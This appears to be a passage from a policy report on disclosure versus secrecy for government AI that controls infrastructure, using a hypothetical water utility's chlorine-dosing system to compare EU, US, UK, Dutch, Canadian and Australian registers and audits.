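The Omnibus did not change Article 49 but shortened one of the registration forms. A vendor that claims the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks must still register its system. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that until July 2026 the entry had to include a short summary of the reasons and the countries where the system was on the market. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union deleted both fields to cut costs. The vendor must still name the legal condition it relies on, and regulators can ask for its full assessment, but the public can no longer read why the vendor thinks the condition applies.

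This form also produces an odd result for infrastructure, because the duty to register exempt systems has no exception for water or energy. If the vendor decides that its dosing software is harmless, it must describe the software in the public EU database, but if it decides that the software could endanger people, the entry goes to a national register that may be closed to the public. There is no obvious security reason for this difference.

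The Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, but not the duty to register under Article 49. That duty therefore seems to apply already but to cover almost no systems yet.

#### Policing and migration

AI for policing, migration, asylum and border control is registered in a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The table uses the European Commission's *Annex VIII* to compare the main fields of a closed entry with those of an ordinary one.

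| Field | Ordinary public entry | Policing and migration entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and trade name | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Status, and countries where it is on the market | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and how the system works | Yes | No |
| Safety certificate, if it has one | Yes | No |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Public authority using it | Yes | Yes |
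| Summaries of the rights and data protection assessments | Yes | No |

Restricting who can read a document normally allows more detail, but here lawmakers restricted access and removed detail as well. Regulators may lose little in practice because they can demand the technical documents separately. They would still need to know which systems to examine more closely, though, and the missing fields would help them choose.

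### American secrecy categories

US law protects infrastructure information under several schemes, each for a different sector. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers infrastructure security information that a company or public body voluntarily gives to the Department of Homeland Security. Once the department accepts it as protected critical infrastructure information, it is exempt from federal and state records laws, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison.

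Sending a disclosure to the federal government probably doesn't let a utility withhold its own copy. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a California appeal court held that the Critical Infrastructure Information Act restricts those who receive protected information from the federal government, not the body that submitted it. The county therefore had to release its digital map of land parcels, even though it had submitted a copy to the federal government. Courts in other states might disagree, but this seems the right reading, since otherwise any local government could make its records secret by sending them to a federal office.

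The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's scheme for critical energy infrastructure information protects specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help someone plan an attack. It excludes information that gives only a facility's general location. A designation lasts at most five years unless the Commission renews it, and people with a legitimate need can read the material if they sign a confidentiality agreement. The scheme doesn't cover water, but a water utility could copy all these features.

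Sensitive security information is the category for transport. Its most useful provision forbids officials from using the label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An airport could withhold the layout of its baggage screening, but not the fact that the screening had failed a test because nobody had maintained it.

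America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their automated controls. The systems certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but keep the assessment themselves. Withholding the assessment is safe, but residents learn only that it exists.

#### The Freedom of Information Act

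Anyone can request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which has nine exemptions. Agencies can withhold classified material, records that another law protects (such as the categories above), and law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. The fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information can qualify if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This ruling is another reason to agree in the vendor's contract on what will be published.

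Two other provisions of the Act favour openness. Since 2016 agencies have been able to withhold most exempt material only if they foresee that releasing it would harm a protected interest. They must also release the rest of a document after removing the exempt passages. But agencies usually release records only when someone requests them, and residents can't request records about a system that nobody has announced. The Act also doesn't cover city utilities, which fall under state records laws with varying security exemptions.

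*Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) shows how difficult the choice can be. Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion at a local weapons depot could reach. The maps would help a saboteur, but they would also help a family decide where to live. The Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not withhold them under an exemption written for personnel rules. Congress soon gave the Defense Department a new exemption for such material, but officials must find in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy. The utility should make the same comparison for each fact it wants to withhold.

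### Defence and intelligence

OMB's memo M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing an AI inventory. The EU AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses. Governments have good reasons to hide how a weapon chooses between targets, but exempting a whole department also covers much less sensitive work. The Army Corps of Engineers, which is part of the Defense Department, runs hundreds of civilian dams. If the Corps let an AI open a spillway gate, it apparently wouldn't have to list that use in a federal inventory.

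These agencies are also under pressure to adopt AI quickly. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential directive called for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

The dispute over Maven, a military targeting system made by the software company Palantir, shows how little outsiders can establish about military AI. In February 2026, as the US-Israeli war on Iran began, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek reports that the Pentagon had not released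 its findings by 26 November 2026.

Both accounts could be partly true, because software can work as designed while using an outdated list of buildings. Publishing Maven's purpose and test totals beforehand might not have prevented the strike. But if the Pentagon had published how old the data could be before an operator had to recheck it, outsiders would at least have a standard for judging the strike, and an enemy would have learned little about any particular target.

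### Which facts help an attacker

A water utility can't claim the secrecy of a targeting system, so it has to consider each fact separately. It should ask whether the fact would help someone do harm, whether that person could easily get it elsewhere, and whether residents or outside engineers would use it. John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, applied a similar test in *Mapping the Risks* (2004) to 629 public sources of federal geographical data. Fewer than 6 per cent looked useful to an attacker, and none seemed essential. The study is old and covered maps rather than control systems, but it suggests that officials who assess facts individually will find far fewer dangerous ones than they feared.

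| Fact | Use to an attacker | Use to the public | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and degree of authority | Slight | High | Public summary |
| AI vendor's name | Some, if the product has a known flaw | Customers can share warnings | Public summary |
| Exact software versions | High: they lead to known flaws | Slight, given a plain label | Restricted annex |
| Test totals and error rates | Slight | High | Public summary |
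| Reviewers' names | Slight: someone could send them fake emails | Readers can check for conflicts of interest | Public summary |
| Dates and results of past drills | Slight | High | Public summary |
| Date of the next drill | Some: staff will be busy | Slight | Restricted annex |
| Network layout | High | Slight | Restricted annex |
| Alarm thresholds and delays | High | Slight | Restricted annex |
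| Unpatched security flaws | Very high | Some | Restricted annex until fixed |

Deciding whether to publish the vendor's name is harder than it looks. In November 2023 attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, apparently because an Israeli company had made it. A published list of controllers would have helped them choose targets. But CISA's alert *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs Used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) attributed the breach to weak password security and a direct connection to the internet, where anyone can scan for such devices. The utility should name the AI vendor, which its tender has probably revealed already, but keep the pump controller's make and model in the annex and change the controller's password.

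Alarm thresholds are easy to publish by accident. The utility's draft list of failures states that an alarm sounds when its two chlorine sensors disagree by 0.1 milligrams per litre. An intruder who knew this could falsify the readings but keep them 0.09 apart, so that the alarm never sounded. The public version should state only that the alarm sounds when the sensors disagree, and that it worked in every test. It should still include the permitted range for the dose, 0.8 to 1.2, because the dialysis clinic needs it.

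For other failure modes, what to publish depends on whether someone could cause the failure on purpose. The utility can safely publish that the AI is untested in floodwater, because an attacker can't cause a flood. But if a malformed network message can freeze the AI, the utility should publish only the effect and the precaution it has taken, and put the trigger in the annex.

The utility should also read the whole summary as an attacker would, since individually harmless facts can be dangerous together. A call-out time, a staff holiday calendar and a job advert for a night technician might reveal the best night for an attack. AI models make it easy to search years of council minutes for such facts. This is a reason to be more careful about publishing new facts, but it also makes hiding those already in old minutes less useful than it used to be.

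### How well secrecy protects

Critics of secrecy often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the equipment, so that only the key needs to be secret. This works for ciphers because people can change a stolen key quickly. A utility can't replace its pipes or old controllers that quickly, so it has a better case for hiding their layout than a cryptographer has for hiding a cipher's design.

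Peter Swire, a law professor, argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that hidden defences work best against a first attack and lose their value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they find. The position of a manual valve at one plant is worth hiding, because an intruder may get only one chance to look for it. A flaw in software that 40 plants use is much harder to keep secret, since attackers can practise on a copy or try each plant in turn.

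Withholding documents also doesn't protect a system from people who already know how it works. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio and stolen equipment to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. He didn't need published documents to do this, so locking out former staff would have protected the shire better than withholding a diagram.

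Officials have a personal reason to withhold too much. If an attacker uses a published fact, everyone will know who approved its publication, but if a hidden fault makes people ill, they may never trace the illness to a redaction. To correct for this, the utility should compare the risk that publishing adds with the risk it removes. Suppose publishing a fact would add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, the plant has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an equally harmful accident, and publication gives outsiders a 5 per cent chance of spotting the cause in time to prevent it. Publishing would then remove 0.05 points of risk and add 0.01, so the utility should publish the fact. If outsiders had only a 0.5 per cent chance, publishing would remove 0.005 points and the utility should withhold it.

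Nobody can accurately measure the benefit or harm of publishing a piece of information. But an official who has to write down a guess for each will find it harder to withhold an error rate, which engineers elsewhere could use, or to publish a network diagram, which would mostly be useless to them.

### A division for the water utility

The utility should write the full file first and then divide it into a public summary and a restricted annex. The summary should contain everything the table of facts assigns to it, with actual figures rather than general assurances. It must not contradict the annex. If the annex records that an alarm failed, the summary can't describe the alarms as reliable, even if the reason for the failure is secret.

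The drinking-water regulator and the independent reviewers should read the whole annex, except any trade secrets the vendor has refused to show. Other plants that run the same software should receive the parts about its flaws. The utility could also follow the energy regulator's practice and give access to people who have a legitimate need and promise confidentiality, such as an engineer from the dialysis clinic.

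A third document, a public note, should list everything the utility has withheld. These entries are invented.

| Withheld | Ground | Who has read it | When the secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network diagram, 4 pages | Shows where an intruder could reach the controls | Regulator, both reviewers | When the utility replaces the network, or August 2031 |
| Alarm thresholds and delays | An intruder could keep false readings just inside them | Regulator, both reviewers | August 2031 |
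| One unpatched security flaw | Someone could exploit it; the AI only advises until the vendor fixes it | Regulator, both reviewers, the vendor, 39 other plants | 30 days after the fix, or 1 February 2027 |
| How the vendor prepared its training data | Trade secret; the vendor has explained the harm in writing | Nobody outside the vendor | August 2028 |

The last row would probably worry readers most, because no independent person has checked the data. They would not learn this from a summary that omitted the subject. The row on the security flaw is deliberately vague, because even naming the faulty part would show an attacker where to look.

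Each ground should describe a specific harm, since "security" alone could justify withholding anything. The utility should also adopt the transport rule against hiding errors or embarrassment. Its staff can propose what to withhold, but the regulator should approve the list, because the project manager would be tempted to classify a bad test result as a security risk. The utility should then check the annex against its state's records law, because a court may not accept a label the utility invented.

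When a date in the last column arrives, the utility should either publish the material or ask the regulator to renew the secrecy and post its reason for asking. An unpatched flaw may well need a renewal, since publishing it on schedule would endanger the people the deadline is meant to protect. But a second or third renewal would show residents that the vendor still hasn't fixed the flaw, and they could reasonably ask why the utility is still paying for the software.

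## Publishing in a register: what the records of different countries show

The utility now has a summary it can publish, but residents will look for it only if they know the dosing system exists. A register solves this problem by listing every system in one place, with a link to its documents. A register's value depends on its legal force, what fields it includes, whether entries appear before launch, how complete it is, and whether outsiders use it. Auditors and researchers have examined the US federal inventory most closely on these points.

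### How the US duty developed

In December 2020, President Trump ordered most US civilian agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, through Executive Order 13960. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. OMB expanded the reporting under President Biden, and its current memo, M-25-21, still requires the inventory, which has now outlasted two changes of president. But the Act requires the inventories for only five years. From about the start of 2028, the requirement will depend only on the executive order and OMB's memo, which a president can withdraw without Congress.

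The Act also leaves the details to OMB, which can already cut fields without a vote. In March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) urged the government to keep the previous year's instructions. OMB's current memo, issued later, kept most of their structure.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the current instructions. Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post the public versions by 28 January 2026. They may withhold an entry only if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. They may not withhold anything to hide inefficiency or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment; much the same rule applies to secret transport information. An agency that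 has waived a safeguard for a system it keeps off the public list must still include that system in a published count.

### What the 2025 totals mean

Fifty-six US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They classed 445 of these uses as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings counts only 41 agencies, probably because the other 15 had no individual uses to list.

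News reports disagree about how fast the total grew. Government Executive gives 105 per cent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70 per cent. They start from different totals for 2024. OMB's first list that year had 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, as FedScoop reported in December 2024. Agencies kept submitting, and by 23 January 2025 OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. The two calculations are:

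3,611 / 1,757 ≈ 2.055, or growth of about 105 per cent

3,611 / 2,133 ≈ 1.693, or growth of about 69 per cent

The lower figure, 69 per cent, is better because the higher one compares a complete list with an unfinished one. But it still overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51 per cent.

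Of the 3,611 uses in the US federal inventory, between 1,480 and 1,818 may be deployed or in pilots. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial website that rebuilt OMB's file in August 2026, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 in none of these stages. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, which equals the total of the pilots, the deployed uses and those 338.

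The high-impact count also needs careful interpretation. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, agencies labeled 175 high-impact in 2025 and removed the special status of 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

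Another 110 uses carry a separate label for AI that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has determined is not. Searching the file for "high-impact" will include these and give a count of 555 instead of 445. Still, the label is useful because it shows outsiders which systems to ask about. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether an AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The chlorine system would meet that test even if it only gave advice.

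### What the fields ask

OMB's guidance has 32 fields. Agencies complete up to 23 of them for any individually listed use, and nine more for some high-impact ones.

| Group | Fields | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reference number, name, agency, bureau, email address | 5 |
| Status | Whether to withhold it, stage of development, whether it is high-impact, topic, type of AI, date it began operating or piloting | 6 |
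| Purpose | Problem it should solve, expected benefits, outputs | 3 |
| Supplier and security | Vendor or in-house, authorisation to operate | 2 |
| Data and privacy | Data used to train or test it, link to open data, whether it involves personal data, link to a privacy assessment, demographic variables | 5 |
| Code | Whether the project has custom code, link to open-source code | 2 |
| Risk (deployed high-impact uses only) | Pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, consultation | 9 |

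Only three of the 32 questions directly concern failure, fallback or review: those on testing, the fail-safe and independent review. A generous count would add those on the impact assessment, potential impacts, monitoring and operator training, making seven. All of these except the one on potential impacts are multiple choice. The water utility could truthfully answer "yes" to the first three without revealing that a faulty sensor had once let the chlorine fall to 0.4 or that reviewers had found both sensors on the same pipe.

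The timing is a bigger problem than the wording. Agencies must list systems that are still in development, so a resident can often learn that one is coming. But OMB's risk questions, including whether the agency tested the system before deployment, apply only to systems already in full deployment. A pilot is exempt even if it is already controlling something.

By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported completed testing for 45 of the 445 high-impact uses and testing in progress for 82, and left the other 318 entries, or 71 per cent, blank. The figures for fail-safes and independent reviews are similar, with 37 in place for each. Some blanks are legitimate, since the 445 include systems that agencies have not fully deployed. The fairer measure of non-compliance is Brookings' finding that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information.

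### What auditors found missing

The first inventories were due in March 2022. That autumn, Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched for them at 220 agencies and sub-agencies, and reported the results in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They found no entries for 168 of them, either in their own inventory or in their parent agency's. Many of the 168 may have had no AI to report, so the researchers also checked 49 bodies that an earlier study had shown to be using machine learning. Twenty-three of these (47 per cent) had published nothing.

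At the time, a missing list could mean that an agency had no AI or that it had ignored the order, the same ambiguity that later made New York's hiring law hard to enforce. OMB has since required agencies that use no AI to post a notice saying so. Even so, the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on small business programmes, that officials, citing missing documentation and staff turnover, could not determine why they had not published one earlier.

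GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already checked the quality of the lists. Twenty large civilian agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use, and the other 15 gave incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out the stage of development, which a resident would need to know whether the system was already running. Two listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

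Auditors found the same mistake when they looked more closely at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The department had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they described AI. Two entries are too few to estimate the error rate for the whole department. DHS fixed the process, and since October 2024 a manager in each part of the department has been responsible for the accuracy of its entries.

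The most thorough audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Auditors compared the agency's internal inventory of AI uses with its other documents and interviewed the staff responsible for tools that seemed to be missing. In June 2025 the inventory had 126 active uses, 65 of which the IRS had marked as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. The auditors found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

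Many entries were also late. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it didn't add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Eleven uses took a year or more to appear. These delays are counted from the start of work, so some of the tools may still have been in development when the IRS listed them. But a register can't give early warning if the agency's inventory team doesn't know about a project.

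Other tools were missing altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible said they hadn't known the contractor was using AI. Criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools that gather online information for building cases. The procurement office had not searched thousands of existing contracts for AI, although an official who tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. A water utility could easily make the same mistake if the supplier of its pump controller added an AI feature in an update, which is another reason for the contract to require the supplier to give notice of such changes.

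Staff cuts made things worse. In early 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews of entries, and by May the team was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials preferred a partial entry to none. That seems right for an internal list, but a resident who read such an entry would learn almost nothing about a system that controls drinking water.

### The British, Dutch, Canadian and Australian records

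Under the UK government's template, Britain's mandatory records have two tiers, a plain summary for the public and technical detail for experts. Ministers promised that by the end of 2025 departments would have published a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, departments met this target, and the total has reached 125 records.

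That is a better result than the American one, but it depends on what departments identified. The promise also excluded their associated public bodies, such as the Environment Agency, which operates the Thames Barrier and other flood defences. The government's online finder, *Algorithmic transparency records*, includes publication dates, so a reader who knows when a tool launched can check whether its record was published before then.

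The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. Its Court of Audit provides the most useful figure on completeness from any country, because it counted AI systems independently of the register. Only about 5 per cent of the 433 systems in its 2024 survey, or roughly 22, appeared in the register. This shows how little of a government's AI a voluntary register can cover. It isn't evidence that agencies broke a rule, because publication was voluntary at the time and some of the 433 systems were no longer in use.

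Amsterdam and Helsinki launched city registers in 2020. The entries are readable and have sections on data, human oversight and risks, but both registers began with very few. Helsinki's first entries were mostly chatbots for services such as parking and maternity clinics. Lawrence and colleagues cite Luciano Floridi, who saw promise in the two registers, and Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who questioned whether such registers work as a form of governance. San José in California started an algorithm register in January 2023.

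Canada's register has the advantage of including many systems before launch, although readers can't tell from it which ones needed an impact assessment.

Since February 2025, Australia has required agencies covered by its AI policy to publish a statement on how they use AI in general, but it doesn't list individual systems. Researchers found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). Even a good statement would cover a whole agency, so it might not mention a particular system, such as one that controls a pump.

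| Register | Legal force | Main contents | Before or after launch | Completeness | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Statute and OMB guidance | Up to 32 fields | Entry can come before; risk answers come after | GAO found gaps in 15 of 20 agencies' lists in 2023 | Journalists, auditors, researchers |
| United Kingdom | Mandatory policy | Summary and technical detail | From pilot or deployment | Departments met their own target; associated bodies excluded | Estonia translated and piloted the format |
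| Netherlands | Voluntary in 2024 | Purpose, data, legal basis, human role | Either | About 5 per cent of surveyed systems in 2024 | Court of Audit |
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | City policy | Purpose, data, oversight, risks | Varies | Few entries at first | Academic debate |
| Canada | Government policy | Purpose, users, developer, status | Often before | No independent count | Academic analysis |
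| Australia | Mandatory policy | One statement for each agency | Not tied to a launch | Many statements hard to find or uninformative | Academic evaluation, change tracker |

### How many entries concern infrastructure

Nobody seems to have counted how many entries in these registers describe AI controlling physical infrastructure. Australia's count is zero by design. For the others, someone would have to read every entry, because the registers aren't built to be searched for this.

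The American file allows a rough guess at how many uses are in critical operational roles. AI Analytics counts 79 uses under transportation and 131 under energy and environment, together just under 6 per cent of the total. But those topics also cover research and forecasting, and a system that controls a building's fire doors might be listed under "other". None of OMB's 32 fields records whether the AI can send commands to equipment, or whether it advises or acts alone.

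The high-impact label doesn't help much either. In 2024 the Department of Transportation reported 66 uses, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that runs dams and nuclear plants, reported 39. Neither marked any as affecting rights or safety. That could be accurate if all of them were research or office tools, but readers had no field to check it against. In 2025 the Department of Transportation had at most two high-impact systems, since it isn't in AI Analytics' table of agencies with such systems, and the agencies listed there account for 443 of the 445. The Energy Department had 29, and readers would have to go through all of them to find out whether any controls part of a power grid.

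Much of the gap exists because central governments often don't run infrastructure. Private companies supply most water in England, and cities do in much of the United States, so a complete register of central government would still leave them out. The Dutch register might be the most promising place to look for AI in infrastructure, because public water boards run many of the country's pumping stations. An agency could make its own register more useful by adding two short fields, one on the worst physical consequence of an error and one on how much authority the AI system has.

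### Who reads registers, and what changes

No published study seems to measure how many residents read these registers. Most evidence of use comes from journalists who check entries, researchers who count them, and auditors who compare them with what agencies actually run. The Federation of American Scientists says the federal list also helps vendors see what the government needs. This is plausible, but vendors would be looking for sales leads rather than checking safety.

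Outsiders also fill some of the gaps. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey by GPAI, an international partnership on AI, covers repositories run by universities, civil society groups and private organisations as well as official ones. A Chilean university runs one of the repositories examined in companion case studies by Arriagada and Garrido (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*. In Australia, the tracker described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* saves successive versions of agencies' statements and compares the wording, so readers can see what an agency has changed without announcing it.

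The clearest case of an entry leading to a withdrawal comes from the US Department of Transportation. In 2023 its inventory stated that the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation was using ChatGPT to help write code. After a reporter asked about the entry, the agency denied using ChatGPT in any system and the department deleted the reference, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*. The original list included three such uses, according to AVweb's *No Chat GPT In The FAA*.

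A register is supposed to prompt questions like that one. But the department called the entry an error and never explained how it happened, even when FedScoop returned to the subject the next year in *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show*. Someone may have entered a use that didn't exist, or an employee may have been using ChatGPT without permission. Unauthorized use would matter much more for safety, but readers can't tell from a deleted line which it was.

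Auditors have also prompted additions. After GAO pointed out that the ID.me tools were missing, the IRS began adding entries for two of them, and its criminal investigators planned to submit seven more uses to the internal inventory. A register may be especially useful to an agency's own staff. GAO found two IRS units with AI tools that analysed the same tax form, and officials in one unit said they might have saved time and money on their newer tool if they had known about the other.

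In all these cases, either the list or the process for compiling it changed. There doesn't seem to be a documented case in which a register entry led an agency to alter or switch off the AI itself. Such cases would be hard to find, since a manager who drops a risky project to avoid listing it leaves no entry. Several agencies also revised their entries around a compliance deadline in April 2026, but that is better evidence that deadlines prompt revisions than that readers do.

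### The complaint that harmless tools come first

Critics of registers say that agencies fill them with systems nobody worries about. Lawrence and colleagues found that in the first American inventories, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had listed 36 uses, mostly for scientific research, while Customs and Border Protection had not listed the facial recognition it used on travellers. Helsinki's chatbots also fit this criticism, as does the 2025 US federal list, in which science is the largest topic with 758 uses.

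Agencies aren't always hiding a system when they leave it out of the register. Customs and Border Protection had already published six privacy assessments of its facial recognition and built a public website about it. Those help a determined researcher, but a register is meant to save residents from having to know where else to look.

A more persuasive argument is that staff learn to write difficult entries by writing simple ones, and that entries for the serious systems come later. By 2025 the federal list had 130 high-impact uses in law enforcement. A full list also lets outsiders check which uses an agency regards as harmless. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses and called only two high-impact. Reporters could question that figure only because the department had also listed the other 445.

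These replies work fairly well for policing and benefits, but not yet for infrastructure, where it is hard to tell whether the serious systems have arrived. They also leave out the staff time that reporting takes. At an agency with as few staff as the IRS team had in 2025, describing a meeting summariser takes time away from systems that could hurt someone. OMB sensibly lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as sorting emails or drafting documents, as long as none is high-impact. But the 20 include managing security controls for information systems, so an AI that guarded the network of a federal dam could be covered only by a generic line if the agency decided it was not high-impact.

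The simplest fix is to register the most consequential systems first. An agency starting a register should enter its critical operational systems before its chatbots.

### An entry for the water utility

None of the national registers would take the utility's entry, so the utility would have to use the city's register, if there is one, or start its own page. The entry should be short enough to read in two minutes and include actual results, since many people will never open the documents behind it. The details here are invented.

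| Field | Entry for the dosing system |
|---|---|
| Permanent number | W-001. The number stays the same if the vendor renames the product. |
| What it does | Sets the chlorine dose for about 160,000 people. A wrong dose could make them ill. |
| Authority | Acts alone between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. An operator must approve anything else. |
| Status | First listed on 2 February. Ran in shadow mode in May and June. Not yet switched on. |
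| Worst failure in testing | Chlorine at the outlet fell to 0.4 while the display showed 1.0. Fixed and retested in simulation, but not in real floodwater. |
| Fallback | Operators set the dose by hand. The last night drill took 2 hours 20 minutes. |
| Review | Two engineers chosen by the state regulator. One issue remains unfixed. |
| Withheld | Four items, with reasons. |
| Documents | Links to the full public summary, the review and all earlier versions. |
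| Corrections | 10 August: we had given the number of people served as 16,000. A resident pointed out the mistake. |

The permanent number would let people follow the system from year to year. Brookings found that this can't be done reliably for some federal agencies' systems because those agencies don't keep such a number. The utility should create the entry when it begins looking for a vendor and add test results as they arrive. Until then, it should write "not yet tested", because readers couldn't tell from a blank whether a test had been done.

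The last row takes almost no work to maintain. If the Department of Transportation had kept one, its ChatGPT entry would still be visible, crossed out, with a sentence explaining what had gone wrong.

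## Making publication a condition of switching on

The utility's register entry lists the dosing system as not yet switched on, but only the general manager's good intentions keep it that way. If the project fell behind schedule, the utility could let the AI start setting the dose on Monday and post the documents in the spring. To prevent that, a rule has to fix the order of the steps, name the official who signs, oblige the utility to stop if it skipped a step, and let someone outside enforce all this. It might read:

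1. The utility publishes its full disclosure at least 30 days before the AI first sets a dose.
2. The general manager then signs a dated decision that lists every published document. Without it, nobody may connect the AI to the pump.
3. If a document is missing, or turns out to be false in a way that affects safety, operators return to manual dosing the same day and stay there until the utility has put it right.
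4. The state's drinking-water regulator can order a return to manual dosing, and any customer can ask a court to do so.

If the utility published on 17 August, the AI could first set a dose on 16 September.

The duty to stop is effective only while the fallback works. If the utility had dismissed its technicians, switching the AI off might be more dangerous than leaving it on, and a regulator or judge would hesitate to order a shutdown. An agency that wanted to keep its AI would then have a reason to let its manual skills decline. The regulator should therefore be able to demand a rehearsal of the fallback at any time.

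### The American rule and its exits

Memo M-25-21 contains most of these parts, including the impact assessment and the signature before launch. For systems already running, OMB gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document the required safeguards, and told them to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. But the memo does not include publication among the steps, and it states in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". That leaves OMB as the main enforcer, while it also wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

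An agency can keep a system running without all the safeguards by running it as a pilot, granting a waiver, or determining that the use is not high-impact after all.

| | Pilot | Waiver | Determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it excuses | All the safeguards, though agencies should apply them where practicable | One or more safeguards | All the safeguards |
| Ground | Limited scale and duration | The safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The AI's output is not a principal basis for a significant decision or action |
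| Who decides | The chief AI officer certifies it | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Renewal | None specified | Every year | None, though the chief AI officer may reverse it at any time |
| Public summary with reasons | Not required | Required | Required |

A determination that a use is not high-impact excuses an agency from the most requirements and is the easiest exemption to get. A manager who can't finish an independent review on time could ask the agency's top AI official for a waiver, which that official would have to report to OMB within 30 days and recertify every year. Or a colleague could determine that the AI is not a principal basis for any decision or action, and the review would no longer be required. We would expect many determinations and few waivers, and that is roughly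 what happened. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Most agencies' compliance plans for 2025 described a process for granting waivers, but FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found no agency that said it had granted one.

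These numbers don't prove that anyone evaded the rules. OMB's presumed categories are broad, so some determinations are bound to be correct. But agencies have an incentive to choose the route with fewer requirements, and OMB could fix that by requiring the same official, yearly renewal and 30-day report for both routes.

The pilot exemption would be a poor fit for the waterworks. OMB wants people to be able to opt in or out of a pilot "when possible", but nobody can opt out of the city's tap water. An agency could treat "when possible" as permission to go ahead without consent. It would be safer to deny the exemption to any pilot whose failure could affect the public.

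### What happened on 3 April 2026

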